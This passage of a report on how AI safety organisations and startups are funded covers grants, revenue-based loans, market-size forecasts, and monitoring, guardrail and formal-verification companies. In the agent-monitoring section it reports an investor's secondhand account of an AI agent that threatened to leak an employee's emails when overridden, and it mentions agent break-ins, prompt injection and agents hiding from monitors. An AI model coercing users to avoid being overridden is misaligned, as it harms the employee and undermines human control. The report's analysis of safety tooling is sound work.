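Relying on donations also limits METR's size. At the $400,000 a year per person used earlier for testing firms, $17 million would pay 40 people for a little over a year. METR can't offer shares that might make an engineer rich. By the *Harvard Law Review* chapter's argument, this is partly an advantage, because staff would gain nothing by making METR more profitable. But METR has to hire people who will work without such shares, and it has to keep persuading a small number of donors to fund it.

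### Grants and loans that a company may repay

A recoverable grant is a donation that the recipient repays only if it succeeds. A foundation might give a startup $2 million and ask for the money back if yearly revenue ever passes $5 million. If a quarter of the money were repaid, $20 million in grants would return $5 million for new ones. The foundation usually gets no shares or votes.

The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation went further and asked for royalties on sales. It paid about $150 million toward drug research at Vertex and at a small biotechnology company that Vertex later bought. When the drugs worked, it sold its royalty rights for $3.3 billion in 2014. It had paid for research years before there was anything to sell, as a venture fund might, but it could justify the money as charity even if the research failed. Critics objected that a charity had profited from drugs that cost about $300,000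 a year per patient. A safety funder that earned royalties on a monitoring tool would have a similar reason to favor a high price.

American tax law lets private foundations count loans and investments made mainly for charitable reasons toward the roughly 5% of assets they must pay out each year. When a borrower repays, the foundation has to give the money out again.

AI safety has few well-documented examples of this kind of financing. OpenAI listed Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation among the investors in its capped subsidiary, so part of any return would have gone to charity. The clearest case of a loan is the roughly $20 million that Jaan Tallinn lent to Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong, for a conference campus in Berkeley. Lightcone can rent out the campus to help pay the interest, and if it defaults, the lender could recover some of the money from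 the property. A research group whose only assets are its staff and computers couldn't offer a lender that security.

Legal scholars have also proposed debt that becomes more expensive if a company abandons its mission. One version, described in the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, requires no repayment as long as the company meets its social goals. Another is a cheap loan that turns into shares if the founders drop the mission, which would dilute the stakes of everyone who pushed for the change. The main doubt raised in the chapter is whether enough lenders would accept such terms. Someone would also have to decide whether a product like Apollo's Watcher counted as abandoning the mission, and the lender would profit from saying that it did.

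### Repaying a loan from revenue

A revenue-based loan suits a company that already has customers. Suppose a testing firm with $8 million in yearly revenue borrows $3 million and agrees to pay the lender 8% of its revenue until it has paid $4.8 million. The firm pays $640,000 a year and finishes after 7.5 years. The lender earns about 12.5% a year if the firm pays yearly, or about 14.5% if it pays monthly, because the money comes back sooner.

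The payments rise and fall with the firm's revenue, but the total stays the same.

| Revenue | Time to repay | Lender's yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| Falls at once to $4m and stays there | 15 years | 6.5% |
| Steady at $8m | 7.5 years | 12.5% |
| Starts at $8m and grows 30% a year | 4.5 years | 16.5% |

The lender doesn't need the firm to become large or be sold. The lender gets no shares and usually no board seat, although the agreement may restrict other borrowing. If the firm stays at $8 million, the founders still own all of it when they finish paying.

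The loan is expensive, though. If a fifth of the firm's revenue is profit, as in the earlier example of a testing firm that stays small, the firm makes $1.6 million a year and the lender takes 40% of that. The firm owes the payment even in a year without profit, because it depends on revenue.

The arrangement fails for a company without revenue, because the payments are 8% of revenue. A research group that earned $200,000 a year from occasional consulting would pay $16,000 a year and take 300 years to repay the loan. A few very successful borrowers can't make up for borrowers who don't repay, because no loan returns more than 1.6 times the money lent. If four out of ten borrowers repay nothing, the lender loses money even when the other six repay in full. Almost two thirds of the venture financings that Correlation counted lost money, so a lender has to choose much safer companies than a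 venture fund does.

Weiss notes that even ordinary loans to startups typically come with a warrant, so that the lender can share in a large success. Founders who want to avoid pressure to grow should check for a warrant, because it gives the lender some of a venture investor's interest in a very large outcome.

### Customers who pay for growth

A company can also grow from its own profits. The testing firm described earlier, with $20 million in revenue, 50 specialists and $4 million of profit, could hire ten more specialists at $400,000 each. Ignoring tax, and if there were enough work for them, the firm would grow by 20% in a year. At that rate it would double in just under four years. The founders would keep control, and if demand stopped growing they could take the profit instead.

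Surge AI reportedly passed $1 billion in yearly revenue in 2024 without outside investors. It sells training data prepared by people, mostly to large AI developers. A few customers can therefore support a very large company if each spends enough. But Surge's data makes models more capable, and developers spend far more on that than on safety tests. A safety company that relied on the same customers would be tempted, as Hobbhahn described, to move from selling tests to selling training environments, which pay better.

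Customers can also commit to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. Stripe, Alphabet and other companies started a fund called Frontier in 2022 with $925 million to pay companies to remove carbon dioxide from the air and store it. Frontier pays some young companies in advance for small amounts of removal and accepts that they may never deliver. It signs larger contracts with more developed companies and pays them only on delivery. In both cases it wants the carbon removed and doesn't need the supplier to become a very large company.

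AI developers could do something similar for safety tools. If ten of them each agreed to buy a test that met a shared standard, at $3 million a year for four years, the supplier could show a bank $120 million of future sales. A binding contract would also make honest testing easier, because a developer couldn't stop paying after a bad result. But if the developers paid only on delivery, a supplier without savings would need an advance or a loan against the contracts to cover salaries while it built the test. The buyers would also have to agree on the standard, and a poor one could commit them to four years of tests for the wrong dangers.

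### Matching the money to the work

Research that is years from a product needs donations or recoverable grants, because it has no revenue to repay a loan and customers can't judge what they would be buying. Its founders move more slowly because they have to wait for grantmakers, and they can't offer engineers shares that might become valuable. They also have to work at a smaller scale. Even $10 million, the low end of Hobbhahn's estimate for computing, is more than half of what METR received through the Audacious Project.

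A steady testing firm can combine customers' payments with a revenue-based loan. With $20 million in revenue, it would pay $1.6 million a year on the $3 million advance and finish in three years. The advance would cover two new sets of tests at the $1.5 million each assumed earlier. The owners could later give their shares to a trust, as Patagonia's did, if they wanted the firm to stay independent after they left. The firm could grow only as fast as its profits allowed, and it could offer staff good salaries and bonuses but not the chance to get rich. It would also need savings, because the loan wouldn't replace the revenue lost if a large customer left.

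A lab that trains frontier models has no realistic alternative to selling shares. The $117 billion that Anthropic kept from its listing is almost 7,000 times METR's Audacious funding, and more than 100 times what OpenAI's first supporters pledged. A lab can limit its investors' control and still raise money on this scale, though it may make decisions more slowly. A low cap on returns would hurt it far more. Investors could buy a rival's uncapped shares instead, and researchers, who are paid partly in shares, could go to work for that rival.

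## Which safety products could reach the size a venture fund needs

A safety company that can't cover its costs with grants, loans or its own profits may have to persuade a fund like the reference fund that the company could be worth $2 billion. That usually starts with an estimate of its market. Founders can estimate this top-down, by taking a share of forecast global spending on AI, or bottom-up, by multiplying the number of likely buyers by what each would pay in a year. The two methods can give very different answers for the same product.

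### Taking a share of AI spending

Suppose a startup tests frontier models for deception. The research firm Dell'Oro Group thinks businesses could spend $400 billion on AI in 2030, according to ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030*. Hobbhahn estimates that computer security is at least 5% of the size of the IT market, and 5% of $400 billion is $20 billion. If testing made up a tenth of that, the testing market would be $2 billion. A company that won a tenth of that market would have $200 million in revenue, enough for a $2 billion exit at ten times revenue.

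But if the only buyers are ten developers paying $2 million each, the whole market is $20 million. Each assumption in the larger estimate sounds modest, but none is based on how many companies need the tool.

Published forecasts differ just as widely. Dell'Oro itself expects spending on the security of AI systems to reach nearly $8 billion by 2030, only 2% of its $400 billion. Forrester's *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* puts governance software, which helps companies track their AI systems and follow the rules, at $15.8 billion, or 7% of spending on AI software. *Rogue agents and shadow AI* (Bellan, 2026) cites an analyst who expects AI security software to be worth $800 billion to $1.2 trillion by 2031. The top of that range is about 150 times Dell'Oro's figure for 2030.

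Definitions account for some of the gap. The British government counted 524 firms that supply AI assurance, meaning tools and services for checking that AI systems work as intended. Only 84 of them specialize in it, according to ICAEW's *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025). Pinsent Masons' *UK government outlines actions to facilitate AI assurance market growth* reports that all 524 firms together employ over 12,000 people and bring in more than £1 billion. Revenue of roughly £83,000 per employee looks more like consulting than software.

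A large spending total can also include the work that a startup hopes to sell. Apart, an AI safety research group, compared $67 billion of yearly investment in AI with $250 million for AI safety, and argued in *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it* that the gap was a commercial opportunity. A reader pointed out that the $67 billion already paid for a lot of work on reliability, monitoring and security, and someone replying for Apart agreed. The post also advised founders to take investment late, so that they keep control and commercial incentives don't take over.

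### Juniper's $276 billion forecast

Juniper Ventures, one of Apollo's investors, forecast that the world market for "AI assurance technology" would grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024) used the forecast to argue that the British government should support the industry.

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways follow Juniper's definition and include any software, hardware or service that helps an organization manage risks from AI. Their examples range from interpretability tools to monitoring devices built into chips, identity numbers for AI agents, and AI systems that do alignment research. Many of these products don't exist yet or are at an early stage. They treat this as a reason to expect "massive growth potential", but it is also a reason for doubt, because nobody knows what customers would pay for products that haven't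 been built.

To reach $276 billion, the market would have to more than double every year for seven years, which would put it at about $14.5 billion in 2026. Gartner (2026), a business research firm, puts 2026 spending on securing AI at $2.8 billion. Gartner counts only software and platforms, so the two figures aren't fully comparable, but Juniper's is about five times as large.

The forecast also implies a very large AI industry. If assurance took 10% of AI spending, which is the upper end of Hobbhahn's range for computer security, total AI spending would have to be about $2.8 trillion. In November 2025, S&P Global projected that generative AI software would bring in $103 billion in 2029. The same growth rate would give $143 billion in 2030, about half of what Juniper expects from assurance alone. S&P Global's projection now looks too low, since Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter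 of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year. But even several times $143 billion would fall far short of $2.8 trillion.

Juniper invests only in AI assurance, so a large market forecast helps it and its companies raise money. DNV, which has long set industrial safety standards, has committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, who work at a think tank, then took a further share of the total. They calculated that British companies could earn almost $24 billion a year if Britain won 8.5% of the market, the same share it has in cybersecurity.

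A company can earn $200 million with less than a thousandth of a $276 billion market, so almost any product that fits the market's definition looks big enough for a venture fund.

### Counting the buyers

Working from the bottom takes two divisions:

required revenue = required exit ÷ revenue multiple

required buyers = required revenue ÷ yearly contract

A company valued at ten times revenue needs $200 million in annual revenue for a $2 billion exit. If each customer pays $200,000 a year, it needs 1,000 customers.

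Both assumptions can be checked against real companies. Rapid7, a listed security company, reports $832 million in annual recurring revenue from over 11,500 customers, or about $72,000 per customer. At that average, a company would need about 2,800 customers to bring in $200 million a year.

Buyers and investors sometimes pay well over ten times revenue for a company. Sacra's *Armis* estimates that Armis, which protects connected devices such as medical equipment, had $340 million in recurring revenue when ServiceNow agreed to buy it for $7.75 billion, about 23 times as much. At that multiple, a $2 billion exit would take only $88 million in revenue, or 440 customers at $200,000 each. Multiples can be even higher for general AI products. *Glean hits $200 million ARR, up from $100 million nine months back* (Garfinkle, 2025) reports that Glean, which sells AI tools to businesses, reached $200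 million in recurring revenue in December 2025. Its investors had last valued it at $7.2 billion, or 36 times that revenue. Ten is therefore a cautious multiple for a fast-growing software company, though it is the top of the range that investors paid for Alice.

The next table applies the formula to six products. Every multiple is an assumption, and testing has a lower one because it needs more labor.

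| Product | Yearly income per buyer | Basis for the income figure | Revenue multiple | Buyers needed for $2bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-model testing | $2m | assumed | 5 | 200 |
| Interpretability | $1m | sourced | 10 | 200 |
| Monitoring of AI agents | $200,000 | assumed | 10 | 1,000 |
| Guardrails for business applications | $72,000 | sourced, from general security | 10 | 2,800 |
| Insurance | $15,000 | assumed | 10 | 13,300 |
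| Formal verification | $200,000 | assumed | 10 | 1,000 |

The $1 million for interpretability is the low end of the seven-figure deals that Goodfire's interviewer described, and the $72,000 for guardrails is Rapid7's average. The insurance figure is 15% of a $100,000 premium. If each insured company also bought a $100,000 certificate, the number of customers needed would fall to about 1,700, although buyers would probably pay a lower multiple for certification work.

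Testing is the only product in the table that clearly has too few potential buyers, since it needs 200 and there are perhaps ten. Interpretability is harder to judge because nobody has published a count of companies that train their own models and would pay $1 million a year to understand them. There are in principle enough ordinary businesses to buy the other four products, so the difficulty is winning those customers from competitors.

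### Monitoring and guardrails

Gartner expects businesses to spend $508 million in 2026 on protecting the AI applications they build and $433 million on controlling how employees use AI. A company would need 21% of that combined spending to reach $200 million in revenue. Gartner expects the two categories to total $1.6 billion in 2027, when the same revenue would require a 12.5% share.

Startups in this field often publish their growth rates but not their revenue. WitnessAI, which monitors employees' use of AI and blocks attacks, raised $58 million in January 2026 after its recurring revenue had grown by more than 500% in a year, according to Bellan. Growth of 500% multiplies revenue by six, so if WitnessAI started the year with $2 million, it ended with about $12 million. To reach $200 million, it would have needed to start with about $33 million.

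Investors are paying for much more growth. Dina (2026), in *Onyx raises $113M to keep humans in control of AI agents*, reports that Onyx reached a valuation of about $640 million four months after it came out of stealth. If later rounds dilute Onyx's new investors as much as they dilute the reference fund, those investors would need an exit of about $7.7 billion to make 7.5 times their money. At a valuation of ten times revenue, Onyx would need $770 million in annual revenue, a tenth of what Gartner expects the world to spend on securing AI in 2028.

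Dell'Oro counted nearly 60 vendors competing for that spending. If they split the $8 billion it forecasts for 2030 equally, each would earn about $133 million, though a few will presumably earn much more than the rest. HiddenLayer raised $100 million in September to protect AI systems as they run, including coding agents like the ones Watcher monitors (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). Larger companies are also entering the market. Cyera, a general security company, raised another $400 million that month and is expanding into agent security (Deutscher, 2026, *Cyera raises $400M more amid AI agent security push*).

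WitnessAI's chief executive, Rick Caccia, told TechCrunch that the company had deliberately picked a part of the problem where OpenAI "couldn't easily subsume you", so it competes mainly with established security companies. Caccia wants it to stay independent, but Gartner expects larger security companies to buy many AI security startups, and those already sold went for much less than $2 billion. Security companies can pass that threshold. Upwind raised $400 million at a $3.8 billion valuation after its revenue quadrupled, but it protects cloud systems in general (Riley, 2026, *Cloud security startup Upwind raises $400M at $3.8B valuation as revenue quadruples*). A monitoring startup might have to become a similarly broad security company, with agents as one of many things it protects.

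### What the large versions would do about severe risks

Of these products, frontier testing addresses severe risks most directly, and it would change the most as it grew. To find 200 buyers, a testing firm would have to sell mainly to ordinary businesses, and frontier work would become a small part of what it does.

Interpretability would keep more of its value for safety. A customer who pays to debug a protein model funds methods that might also reveal deception in a language model. Safety benefits only if those methods work on language models and frontier developers can use them.

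Agent monitoring probably best combines a large market with relevance to severe risks, because a monitor that catches an agent deleting files can also look for one that resists its user. Barmak Meftah, whose firm invested in WitnessAI, told TechCrunch about an agent that threatened to send an employee's inappropriate emails to the board of directors when the employee tried to override it. The story is secondhand and comes from an investor, but it closely resembles what safety researchers fear from more capable systems. A monitor sold to businesses could still miss serious problems, because the most dangerous models may first misbehave inside the company that trains them, where no outside product is running. An agent trying to hide would also be harder to catch than a careless one.

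Guardrails for business applications would contribute less. They mostly filter the inputs and outputs of a particular application. One of the main attacks they block is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the AI in a web page or document. Gartner predicts that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on AI agents will exploit prompt injection or weak access controls. Tighter access controls could also contain a misaligned agent, as Hobbhahn argued. But a guardrail on a bank's chatbot doesn't affect a criminal who uses another model, or a developer that loses control of its own.

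A large insurer of AI agents would, like AIUC today, do more to prevent ordinary losses than catastrophes.

### &Truth and Sequent

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that software meets its specification, a precise statement of what the software should do. Unlike a test, which checks only the cases someone thought to try, a proof covers every case. Specialists used to need months or years to write proofs by hand, so few companies outside fields like aircraft controls could afford them.

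AI is making formal software verification much cheaper. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude, in a project with the startup Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

A week later, a new public benefit corporation called &Truth announced it had raised $70 million, about 17 times the median seed round. Its founders are the computer scientists Clark Barrett and Ilya Sergey and the former investment manager Chris Hsu. Ullrich, one of the architects of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, has joined them while keeping a role at the nonprofit that develops Lean (Ullrich, 2026). The company said the money came from leaders in AI safety and venture capital, but it named no investors and gave no valuation,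 as Kim (2026) notes in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*.

&Truth has not announced a product or a customer. TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* reports the company's claim that AI already speeds up verification by 100 times or more, and that its own tools add another factor of 100. If both figures are right, a proof that once took three years would take less than three hours. The company is also working on a "specification factory" to turn a business's requirements into statements that a computer can check.

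Sequent, in London, has raised $2.2 million. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, reports that Tallinn's investment firm, Metaplanet, co-led the round with Frachtis. In 2021 Charles Cooper, now Sequent's chief executive, accidentally introduced a flaw into Vyper, a programming language for the blockchain Ethereum. Two years later, attackers used it to take more than $60 million from the cryptocurrency exchange Curve and other projects. Ramana Kumar, a former safety researcher at Google DeepMind, offered to help prove that the repaired software was correct, and that work became Sequent.

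Sequent's product, Alan, lets engineers state a rule in plain language, such as "no user can withdraw more than their balance." AI searches for a proof, and a separate program that uses no AI checks every step. Curve is now a paying customer. Alan has proved that no sequence of actions can take more than a set amount from depositors in one type of Curve pool.

The two companies need very different outcomes. The next table assumes that each sold an 18% stake, the median for a seed round, and that its investors want 7.5 times their money after the reference fund's later dilution.

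| | &Truth | Sequent |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $70m | $2.2m |
| Implied valuation | $389m | $12m |
| Exit needed | $4.7bn | $147m |
| Revenue needed at ten times | $467m | $15m |
| Customers needed at $200,000 | 2,300 | 73 |

The share sold to investors is a guess for both companies. If &Truth's investors took 30% instead, the company would need only a $2.8 billion exit and 1,400 customers.

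Sequent could satisfy its early investors by specializing in blockchain companies, at least until it needed a larger funding round. Cooper already has a bigger market in mind, and argues that banks and governments can no longer rely on keeping their old code private now that AI can help attackers. To reach the size a venture fund needs, &Truth would have to become a routine part of how companies write software. It plans to release its basic libraries for free, so it would presumably charge for automation built on them.

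An older firm in the same field stayed small. Runtime Verification has sold formal verification and security audits since 2010 and has about 25 senior engineers. If each brought in $400,000 a year, its revenue would be $10 million, which is two thirds of what Sequent needs and about 2% of what &Truth needs. Cheaper proofs could help such firms grow, but they also make it easier for customers to do the work themselves. The trading firm Jane Street is building its own formal methods team because AI has lowered the cost. ARIA, a British government research agency, is funding a free set of verification tools, described in its *Safeguarded AI*. Cooper and Kumar are also involved in the Foundation for Verified Software, a nonprofit that wants to maintain such tools as public goods.

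Some researchers think verification could eventually control advanced AI itself. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argued that people should build general AI to provably meet human requirements, with help from interpretability, and that nothing else could guarantee control. The products on sale are far from that goal. A proof covers only what is in its specification, and "never take more than this amount" is much easier to write in mathematics than "never deceive anyone". Kumar knows this difficulty from studying, at DeepMind, how AI systems satisfy the letter of a rule while missing its point.

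Verified software would still reduce some severe risks, because an AI agent or a criminal using one would find fewer weaknesses to exploit. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* proposes using verification to protect critical infrastructure. A company that sold proofs to power grids and hospitals could therefore be large and stay close to its safety purpose. But the startups' first markets are closer to finance. Sequent began with blockchains, and Pramaana Labs is starting with tax, medical diagnosis, cybersecurity and financial compliance, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026).

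### What would enlarge the narrow markets

Incidents can raise demand quickly. Zenity, which monitors AI agents, announced a $125 million round in August 2026, and *Zenity raises $125m to secure AI agents, not models* (Dina, 2026) presented that summer's break-ins by OpenAI's agents as proof of the danger. Zenity had probably been negotiating the round before the break-ins, so they can't fully explain it. The clearest effect on a narrow market was OpenAI's interest in Goodfire, but that was one buyer with an urgent problem. If nothing else goes wrong for a year, other buyers may cut their budgets again.

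Governments could offer steadier demand. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, 2026) looks at defense and security agencies, which have reason to worry about severe failures because a faulty military system can kill people. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways want safety standards written into all government purchasing, and they proposed £50 million (about $67 million) for prizes and payments that depend on results. That is a third of what one company needs every year for a $2 billion exit, so it could help a safety product get started but couldn't support a venture-sized business.

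Legal duties would last longer. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, document incidents and keep the models secure. It affects only a few developers, so it adds few buyers. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways also suggest compulsory standards for AI in critical national infrastructure. If 1,000 operators of power grids, hospitals and similar services each had to spend $200,000 a year on testing, the market would be $200 million. A firm valued at ten times revenue would need that entire market to be worth $2 billion, but its work would address severe risks much more directly than testing shopping assistants would.

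New buyers don't help a testing company that can't examine the product. Burges Salmon's *AI assurance* lists limited access to information about new models as an obstacle for outside suppliers in Britain, along with inconsistent terminology and uncertainty about which tools work. A law giving approved testers a right of access could therefore enlarge the market without requiring anyone to buy more tests.

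Liability could enlarge the testing market without adding any buyers. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a developer's model will cause $10 billion of damage, for which the developer would be fully liable. Its expected loss is $100 million a year. If outside testing reduced the chance by a fifth, the developer would save an average of $20 million a year and could sensibly spend up to that much on testing. Ten such developers could provide $200 million a year, which is the revenue a company needs if it is valued at ten times revenue, or half of what a testing firm needs if it is valued at five times revenue.

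In practice a developer would spend some of that money on its own staff, and courts might struggle to trace the damage to one model. Liability also gives developers less reason to prevent the worst accidents, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Its shareholders would lose no more from a $10 trillion disaster than from one just large enough to bankrupt it.
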